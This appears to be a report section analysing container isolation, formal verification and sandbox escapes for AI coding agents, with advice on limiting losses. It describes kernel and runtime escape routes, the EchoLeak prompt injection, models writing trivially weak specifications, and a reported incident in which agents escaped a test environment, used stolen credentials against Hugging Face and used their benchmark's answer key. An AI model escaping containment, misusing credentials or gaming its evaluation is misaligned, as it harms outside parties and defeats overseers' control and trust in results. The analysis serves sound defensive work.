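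Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework, with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and use only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps. When the model chooses a forbidden action, the framework does nothing. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and that Python code is what runs.

The guarantee applies only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified framework. Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, and they recommend running the framework in a sandbox to limit the damage if one of these fails. A kernel flaw would matter less here than in an ordinary container, because an agent that can only choose from four types of action has no obvious way to run an exploit. The same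 restriction would prevent the agent from doing most of a programmer's work.

The example agent needs a command line, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a framework loses most of its guarantee if it offers one. If "run the tests" is an approved tool, the proof shows that the agent ran the tests and used no unapproved tool. It doesn't cover what the tests do, and the agent wrote them. For a coding agent, the proof would be more useful for the few actions that can be narrowly defined, such as pushing code. A verified program outside the container could hold the access token and accept only pushes to one branch of one repository.

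The policy restricts individual actions but doesn't track data from one action to the next, so it also isn't a noninterference policy. An agent could read a secret in its workspace, which the policy permits, and then pass it to an approved tool that sends it elsewhere.

### AI-written proofs and their cost

Moon and Varshney used two Claude models to write most of the specification and proof. Their pipeline reads a program built on the framework, writes a specification and a proof in Dafny, and repairs the proof when the verifier rejects it. In four runs on two small programs, Dafny accepted every final proof. Each run used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens, around the initial limit of 2.5 million for a single escape attempt in SandboxEscapeBench. Verification took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through a program.

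That is far less work than 25 person-years, but PocketFlow's main loop is also far simpler than a kernel. Moon and Varshney say the method's real test will be frameworks with dozens of action types. Their results show that AI can write small proofs of this kind with little help, but provide no direct evidence about a project the size of seL4 or Nitro.

Proofs are a good task for AI models in one respect, because a mechanical checker can reject a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. An operator could therefore accept a proof even from a model it distrusted. It could not accept a specification in the same way, because the checker only establishes that the program meets the specification. A model that writes both can make the proof easier by specifying something trivial.

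To reduce this risk, Moon and Varshney hide the program from the model that writes the safety property, so the model can't simply describe what the program already does. Their pipeline also tests each specification by removing most of the proof's content and then by inserting a plausible error. The verifier must reject both altered versions. If either passes, the specification is too weak to be useful.

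Moon and Varshney repeated the runs with the program visible to test whether hiding it had made a difference. One program had an important action that didn't fit their template for safety properties, and the model that could see the program left the matching field empty. The resulting rule was true only because it applied to nothing, much as "every file the agent opened was in its workspace" is true of a log that never records any files. The specification passed all the tests and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing restricted the action. Moon and Varshney propose a further check for such empty rules. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, most of the remaining human work will probably be reading specifications and looking for gaps like this.

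### How a proved system can still fail

The empty rule is an example of a wrong specification. The proof was valid, but it didn't prove the property anyone wanted. Such errors can be hard to notice because the system passes every formal check, and they are harder to find in a specification as long as Nitro's.

A false assumption can also limit what a proof establishes. In 2010, the seL4 team assumed that the hardware was correct, eight years before Meltdown and Spectre became public. A proof about a model that leaves out caches and timing remains valid when such an attack is discovered, but it doesn't cover everything a program can observe. AWS addresses this mainly through the design of its servers. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share processor cores or the caches closest to them. This design rule prevents attacks that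 need those shared parts, but it isn't part of the noninterference proof.

Attackers can also target the code that the proof doesn't cover. In the original seL4 this was the start-up code and the assembly, and in Nitro it includes the management of PCI devices. Unproved code is usually a small part of the trusted computing base by number of lines, but it tends to deal directly with hardware, which makes it both difficult to verify and attractive to attackers. With a proof, reviewers at least know to concentrate on this code.

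Finally, a system can do harm while working exactly as specified. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot leaked sensitive data without the user doing anything. Chhabra and colleagues also warn of attackers who misuse an agent's calendar or other connected services. A proof of isolation doesn't cover these cases, because the agent uses access that its operator granted. To exclude them, the specification would have to distinguish proper from improper uses of that access, and nobody knows how to define that distinction formally for a task as open-ended as writing code.

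The table applies these limits to the types of failure that the example team faces. It assumes a correct specification and a valid proof.

| Type of failure | Example | Would a proof of isolation exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | The team mounts the Docker socket in the agent's container | Only if the proof covers the team's actual settings; otherwise it treats the access as authorised |
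| Runtime flaw | runc follows a link that an attacker has swapped | Yes, if the proof covers the runtime and its handling of files |
| Kernel flaw | CVE-2026-80521, the error in cleaning up sockets | Yes, if the proof covers all the code that runs with the kernel's privileges |
| Side channel | Spectre | Only if the model includes caches and timing, and the processor behaves as modelled |
| Leak through an approved domain | Claude Cowork uploads files to an attacker's account at Anthropic | No, because the network rules permit the traffic |

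## Does the lack of proof undermine reliance on containers?

A team that knows how containers fail might decide to stop using them for agents, or at least for agents that could do serious harm. The argument for that decision has six steps:

1. A container's isolation rests on a large, unproved body of code and settings, in which people keep finding escapes.
2. A capable compromised agent can use some of those escapes, and it can do harm without them.
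3. A container therefore lowers the expected damage but sets no upper limit on it.
4. Some deployments need an upper limit.
5. Only a formal guarantee supplies one.
6. Those deployments should therefore not rely on an unproved container.

The conclusion that containers merit less confidence than they often get depends only on the first three steps of the argument. The stronger conclusion, that some deployments should use only sandboxes whose isolation has been formally proved, also depends on the fourth and fifth steps, which are easier to dispute.

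### Escapes keep appearing, but not for every container

Depthfirst, the security company that reported the socket flaw CVE-2026-80521, claims that containers are no longer a security boundary. According to Cybernews, much of its case rests on the patch gap, the time between a flaw becoming public and distributions shipping the fix. An AI model can now write an exploit in one attempt once a flaw is public, so even attackers with few resources can use it during that gap. The claim is mostly about how difficult an attack is. Containers have always shared the host's kernel, but exploiting a kernel flaw used to require scarce expertise.

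*The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) describes every container as one kernel bug away from a breakout. Such bugs keep turning up. The Hacker News' *Container Security* lists SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564), a use-after-free bug dating from 2008 in the kernel's code for the SCTP network protocol. Researchers at Tencent reported in August 2026 that they had used it to escape from a container to the host.

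But an agent can escape through a kernel bug only if it can reach that bug. SCTPhantom works only where SCTP is available, and few coding agents need SCTP. Wiederhake may also overestimate how exposed a typical container is. He lists CVE-2026-53362, an error in how the kernel splits up IPv6 packets, and says that exploiting it requires creating network namespaces, which he says unprivileged containers can do by default. An unprivileged process normally has to create a user namespace first, and the default pod in Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* could not do that. Rickerd failed to escape in either of his tests for Red Hat, although both kernels were vulnerable.

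Hardening of this kind works best on code the agent doesn't need. GhostLock needed only ordinary threading calls, and The Hacker News reports that its finders' exploit worked in 97% of their tests. Rickerd himself began his account of the first test, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), by warning readers that their default controls probably weren't stopping Copy Fail.

A hardening measure can also open a new route for attackers. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* argues that sandboxes which rely on user namespaces may expose more of the kernel than they protect. Running the container inside a user namespace did stop seven of the nine runtime exploits that Reeves and colleagues tested. But a process that can create its own user namespace becomes root within it and can then reach kernel code previously closed to it. Attackers could reach CVE-2026-23111, the flaw with the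 misplaced exclamation mark, this way. It is probably best to run the container in a user namespace and stop programs inside from creating more.

The first step of the argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A hardened, fully updated container may have no usable escape on a given day, but its operator cannot know that.

### Poor construction as an explanation

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells working environments for programmers and AI agents, blames poor sandbox construction for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The chief executive argues that badly built sandboxes are easy to leave, that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome, and that the industry's real problem is that it can't tell good sandboxes from bad ones.

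The article recommends a scoring scheme from March 2026 called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including compute isolation, the network, credentials and logging, and scores each one's strength from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if the confined program can ignore the restriction, and 2 if the program can't get around it from inside but the operator could reconfigure it. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces the restriction irreversibly, and 4 if the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

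Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public accounts. The credentials layer scored 0 or 1 because the agents had used stolen credentials to move into Hugging Face's production systems. This supports the charge that the environment was poorly built, at least at that layer. The network layer scored 2. Its only permitted exit was a proxy, which had a previously unknown flaw that let the agents run code on it.

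The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, and the network layer that failed had a passing score. A careful builder can still install a proxy with an unknown flaw. If every such flaw is later counted as poor construction, no escape could ever disprove the theory that poor construction causes escapes. The taxonomy also lets operators combine products and take the best score for each layer, which overlooks flaws that defeat several products at once. It gives a kernel-enforced restriction a 3 because the confined program can't undo it, but an attacker who controls the kernel can.

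The incident is weak evidence about containers. OpenAI described the environment only as "highly isolated" and named no mechanism, so outsiders can't tell whether a better configuration would have prevented the incident. Poor configuration explains many container escapes, including every one that goes through a mounted Docker socket, but it doesn't explain GhostLock or the AF_UNIX flaw.

### Could an agent use an escape before anyone stopped it?

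The usual evidence that agents can escape containers comes from SandboxEscapeBench, which tested them on systems with planted weaknesses and no active monitoring. Nobody has published success rates for an updated, monitored server, which would be a much harder target.

That doesn't make the odds of escape negligible, because during the patch gap an agent can use a flaw that somebody else has already found and explained. Attackers also use known flaws outside laboratories. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* reports that the US government added that flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 27 August 2026.

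Monitoring might catch an attempt to exploit an unknown flaw. Rickerd argues that the behaviour around such exploits is recognisable even when the flaw is new, because a web application has no ordinary reason to create user namespaces or run a program that switches users. That argument is weaker for a coding agent, which compiles and runs unfamiliar programs all day. An operator could still forbid the few actions that the project never needs.

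Monitoring would also have to stop the agent automatically, because a person reading alerts would be too slow. The public GhostLock exploit gets root in about five seconds, according to Wiederhake. Gridinsoft also warns that ordinary application-level monitoring may miss part of an attack that exploits CVE-2026-53362, because the important step is a write to kernel memory. An attacker who has taken over the kernel could then disable any monitoring on the same machine.

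The other half of the second step, that an agent can do harm without escaping, is hard to dispute. The example agent can leak the repository or push a backdoor using access the team gave it on purpose.

If a usable escape is possible at all, the third step follows, though "no upper limit" isn't literally true. The damage is limited to what the agent can reach through the host, its credentials and its network connections.

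### Accepting the odds of a large loss

Most businesses accept a small chance of a large loss and buy insurance, rather than demand an upper limit on their losses. Coder's chief executive advises organisations to decide for themselves how much risk to accept. This is a good answer to the fourth step when an agent can harm only its operator.

An operator who wants to accept a 1% risk has to know that the risk is about 1%. Suppose a company expects ten compromised agents a year and will tolerate a 1% chance that any of them escapes. If escapes are independent, each compromised agent can have at most about a 0.1% chance of escaping. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need to run about 3,000 realistic escape attempts without one success.

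Failed escape attempts would prove little about a container's security, because attempts against the same kernel and settings aren't independent. A company would also have to repeat the tests after each significant kernel update, and the results would become obsolete whenever somebody published a new exploit. The company therefore has to guess how likely an escape is. A guess is good enough if the company would lose a few days of work at worst, but not if an escape could put it out of business.

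Risk appetite also covers only the losses that the operator will bear. Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's test, and a cloud provider's customers don't choose how much risk the provider takes with their files. When the loss would fall mainly on others, the operator's willingness to take the risk doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. So some deployments do need a limit, or at least odds so low that no container test could establish them.

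### Limits that survive an escape

The fifth step is the claim that only a formal guarantee can supply such a limit. The simplest counterexample is a server with nothing valuable on it, since we know without a formal proof that an agent can't steal files that aren't there.

Operators can limit losses in several other ways, but some depend on the same boundary that the agent has broken. The table covers the case where the example agent has escaped and has root on the server.

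| Limit on the loss | What enforces it | Does it survive the escape? |
|---|---|---|
| No other team's files on the server | Their absence | Yes, unless the server can reach them over the network |
| A token that can push to only one branch | The code-hosting service | Yes, for that token |
| A spending cap on the model account | The model provider | Yes |
| Network rules on the server | The host's kernel | No |
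| Network rules on a separate firewall | Another machine | Yes, unless the agent also defeats the firewall |
| A key held by a proxy on the server | The host's kernel and the proxy | No |

A restriction still holds after an agent escapes its container if another machine enforces it, or if the thing at risk is not on the host. The other machine has not been proven correct either, but the agent would need a second flaw to get past it.

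*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes that mixes both kinds. It uses a rule, credited to Simon Willison and Meta, that serious harm usually requires one session to combine three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of them from a session is supposed to sharply limit the damage, even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

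However, Podala Narasimha lists the node's kernel and the container runtime among the design's trusted components. If the node enforces the network rules, they restrict the agent only until it escapes its container. The design also has a policy in the Kubernetes control interface that forbids agents to delete workloads, even if they call the interface directly with a stolen token. But the policy covers only the agents' own accounts, so it would presumably not apply to an agent that reached the node and took a token from another pod.

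The design is meant to prevent this by running generated code in gVisor or a microVM with no token in it. The preprint contains no measurements of how well the design works.

These limits make the example agent less useful. It can't do its job without a repository or a way to deliver code, so some loss is always possible. But the team can choose how large that loss is without proving anything about Linux, so the fifth step is false as stated.

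### Provable safety and its critics

Some researchers want to prove much more than the isolation of a container. *Provably Safe Systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro, presents proof as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with expert human ability at any task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes modelling the relevant part of the world, writing a formal specification of safety, and proving that the AI system satisfies it. These proposals extend to drones and DNA synthesis machines. If their premise is right, an unproved sandbox is only a temporary measure, because a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find any flaw in it.

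Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even a perfect software proof would leave about 80% of the risk.

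Dickson's second objection is that even with a valid proof, someone still has to establish that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. He also expects AI to help more with writing proofs than with modelling the world or specifying what counts as harm, which he considers harder.

A reader commenting on the essay accepts some of Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro but says he attacks stronger claims than those in the proposals. For instance, Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies, but the proposals include the much narrower idea of a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

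Isolation is closer to the reader's narrow example than to Dickson's broad one. Whether one program can read another's memory depends on the computer's internal state, which a formal model can represent fairly well, and seL4 and AWS's Nitro engine show that proofs of isolation are feasible. Two of Dickson's points still apply. The proofs assume the hardware behaves as modeled, and AWS customers can't inspect the server, so they have to trust that AWS runs the proved code.

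*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a position between the two camps. The speaker favours using AI to develop formally verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because verified tools couldn't compete with generally capable AI. That view is consistent with treating a formally verified hypervisor as a better component, a much more modest claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's.

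### Which conclusion the premises support

The strong conclusion depends on a double standard, because a proof and a container can each supply an upper limit only under assumptions. A proof guarantees that the agent can't reach the other teams' files if the processor, the compiler and the unproved code all work correctly. A container can offer the same guarantee if the kernel, the runtime and the settings all work correctly.

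A proof's assumptions are much more credible than a container's. The container's guarantee holds only if millions of lines of reachable kernel code contain no exploitable error. OpenAI's agents wrote exploits for 948 kernel flaws in one project, so this assumption is almost certainly false for an ordinary user's account and doubtful for a container. A proof has fewer assumptions, and reviewers know where to look for errors in them. This is a good reason to trust a proved boundary more, but the difference is one of degree, so it supports only the weak conclusion.

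There are many levels of protection between a default container and a formally proven one. gVisor publishes a list of serious Linux flaws that its sandbox withstood, including errors in copy-on-write and network packet handling. The project chose the entries itself and says the list isn't comprehensive, and it marks at least one other flaw as patched instead of defended. Even so, a boundary can stop many real attacks without a proof. Ed Woodruff, an engineer known as Low Level, makes a similar case for virtual machines in comments quoted by Cybernews. He notes that one researcher found four flaws in KVM, but he thinks the rest of the kernel contains vastly more.

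Depthfirst recommends moving untrusted code to microVMs, which also have no full proof of isolation, so it doesn't treat the lack of proof as disqualifying. Its claim that containers aren't a boundary is best read as advice not to rely on a container alone against a capable attacker. The literal claim would be wrong, because containers still stop agents that have no working exploit.

Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Depthfirst sells AI-based security, Red Hat sells OpenShift, and AWS sells servers with a partly proved hypervisor. Edera's *AI agent VM escape* describes isolation as a spectrum, criticises the amount of code that KVM-based products expose, and presents the company's own hypervisor as the better choice. Coder benefits if customers think that good configuration solves the problem. Their advice differs in ways that match their products, so the points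 they agree on deserve more weight. None of them claims that the kernel is free of exploitable flaws, and even Red Hat, which has the most to gain from trust in containers, recommends several layers of defence and patching promptly.

Without a formal proof of isolation, operators who need a limit on their losses should not rely on a container to provide it. They can limit losses by keeping valuable things out of the agent's reach and enforcing the important restrictions on other machines. Where that is impossible, they need a much stronger boundary than a container.

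### A coding agent on a disposable repository

Suppose the example team wants its agent to experiment with an open-source project. It rents a virtual machine for the session, copies the public code onto it and deletes the machine afterwards. The agent's token can push only to a separate copy of the project, and a developer reviews any change before the team uses it.

An ordinary container is enough here. If the agent escapes, it gains a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value, and the cloud provider is responsible for that machine's outer boundary. The team could lose the machine's rent, the model budget and some of a developer's time. The team should also enforce its network rules outside the machine, so that an escaped agent can't attack other people's systems.

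Janet Kuo gives stricter advice in Superuser, a publication of the foundation behind Kata Containers. She says agents that run generated code or shell commands need strict sandboxing, while those that only summarise text may be fine in standard containers. Her rule depends on what the agent does, but what it could damage may matter more. An agent that only summarises a company's confidential email runs no code, but it could do far more harm than this one.

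The answer changes if a developer runs the same agent in a container on a laptop. The repository is still disposable, but an escape would expose the developer's keys, email and other projects.

### Code from many customers on one host

A company that runs many customers' code on shared servers can't remove the valuable data, because that data belongs to the customers. Anyone can become an attacker by opening an account, and customers can't choose who shares their server. The Hacker News notes that Cloudflare, not the customer, picks the server a container runs on.

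Researchers have already demonstrated container escapes on shared AI services. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) show a malicious container escaping to the DigitalOcean machine that ran it. The two Wiz researchers worked with DigitalOcean, NVIDIA and Replicate, another AI hosting company, to fix the problems, and they recommend adding virtualisation or a sandbox such as gVisor.

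A provider can limit how many customers one container escape exposes by putting fewer on each server. With 100 customers on a server, an escape puts up to 99 others at risk; with ten, the maximum is nine. This doesn't limit the total loss, because an attacker could open more accounts to reach other customers' servers, and a kernel flaw on one server is probably present on all the others. For a customer who would be especially harmed by losing its data, a separate physical server is safer.

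A stronger boundary around each customer's code also doesn't protect the services that all customers share. In October 2026, Dell fixed flaws in its storage software for Kubernetes that could give an attacker root access to the nodes. A proof is more valuable in this case than in the other two, because the provider can't eliminate the risk through design and would spread the cost of the proof across thousands of servers. But the proof would have to cover storage and networking as well as memory, and AWS's proof does not yet cover the management of storage and network cards.

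### Tests of a model with strong cyber abilities

Researchers who test a model's hacking skills tell it to attack targets, and they often remove the restrictions that would normally make it refuse. OpenAI had done this before the July incident to measure the most its models could do. Such a model may find new flaws in the sandbox, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did when a Trail of Bits researcher asked it to escape a virtual machine. If a model being tested reaches the internet, outsiders bear much of the loss.

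A container should play almost no part in the safety case for such a test. A proof of the hypervisor wouldn't be enough either, since OpenAI's agents got out through a proxy provided as a permitted exit. Singh and colleagues offer a useful rule: a claim deserves no more confidence than the weakest evidence it depends on. The claim that a test can't harm outsiders depends on the network, the credentials, the monitoring and the ability to stop the run, as well as on the sandbox, so even excellent evidence about the sandbox can't make up for an untested proxy.

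The best limit is to have no route to the outside. Researchers can copy the software a test needs onto a separate network beforehand, build imitation targets there, and use credentials that work nowhere else. They also have to guard the connection to the model, which is a possible exit unless the model runs on the same closed network. Some realistic tests are impossible without an outside connection. A laboratory that wants to run them is accepting a risk on other people's behalf and should have to justify that separately.

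Containment also protects the validity of test results. Singh and colleagues include attacks on the test apparatus in their threat model because an agent that tampers with its own test corrupts the evidence. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and used the answer key to their own benchmark. A score from such a run no longer measures what the researchers meant to test.

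Coder's chief executive proposes an automatic kill switch as the first line of defence, followed by safety officers at each laboratory who can stop a run, with outside standards and audits above both. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear industry and puts the automatic control first because nothing else would act fast enough. For a test like this one, the switch should be on separate hardware that cuts the network connection or the power, so an agent that has taken over the test machines can't disable it.
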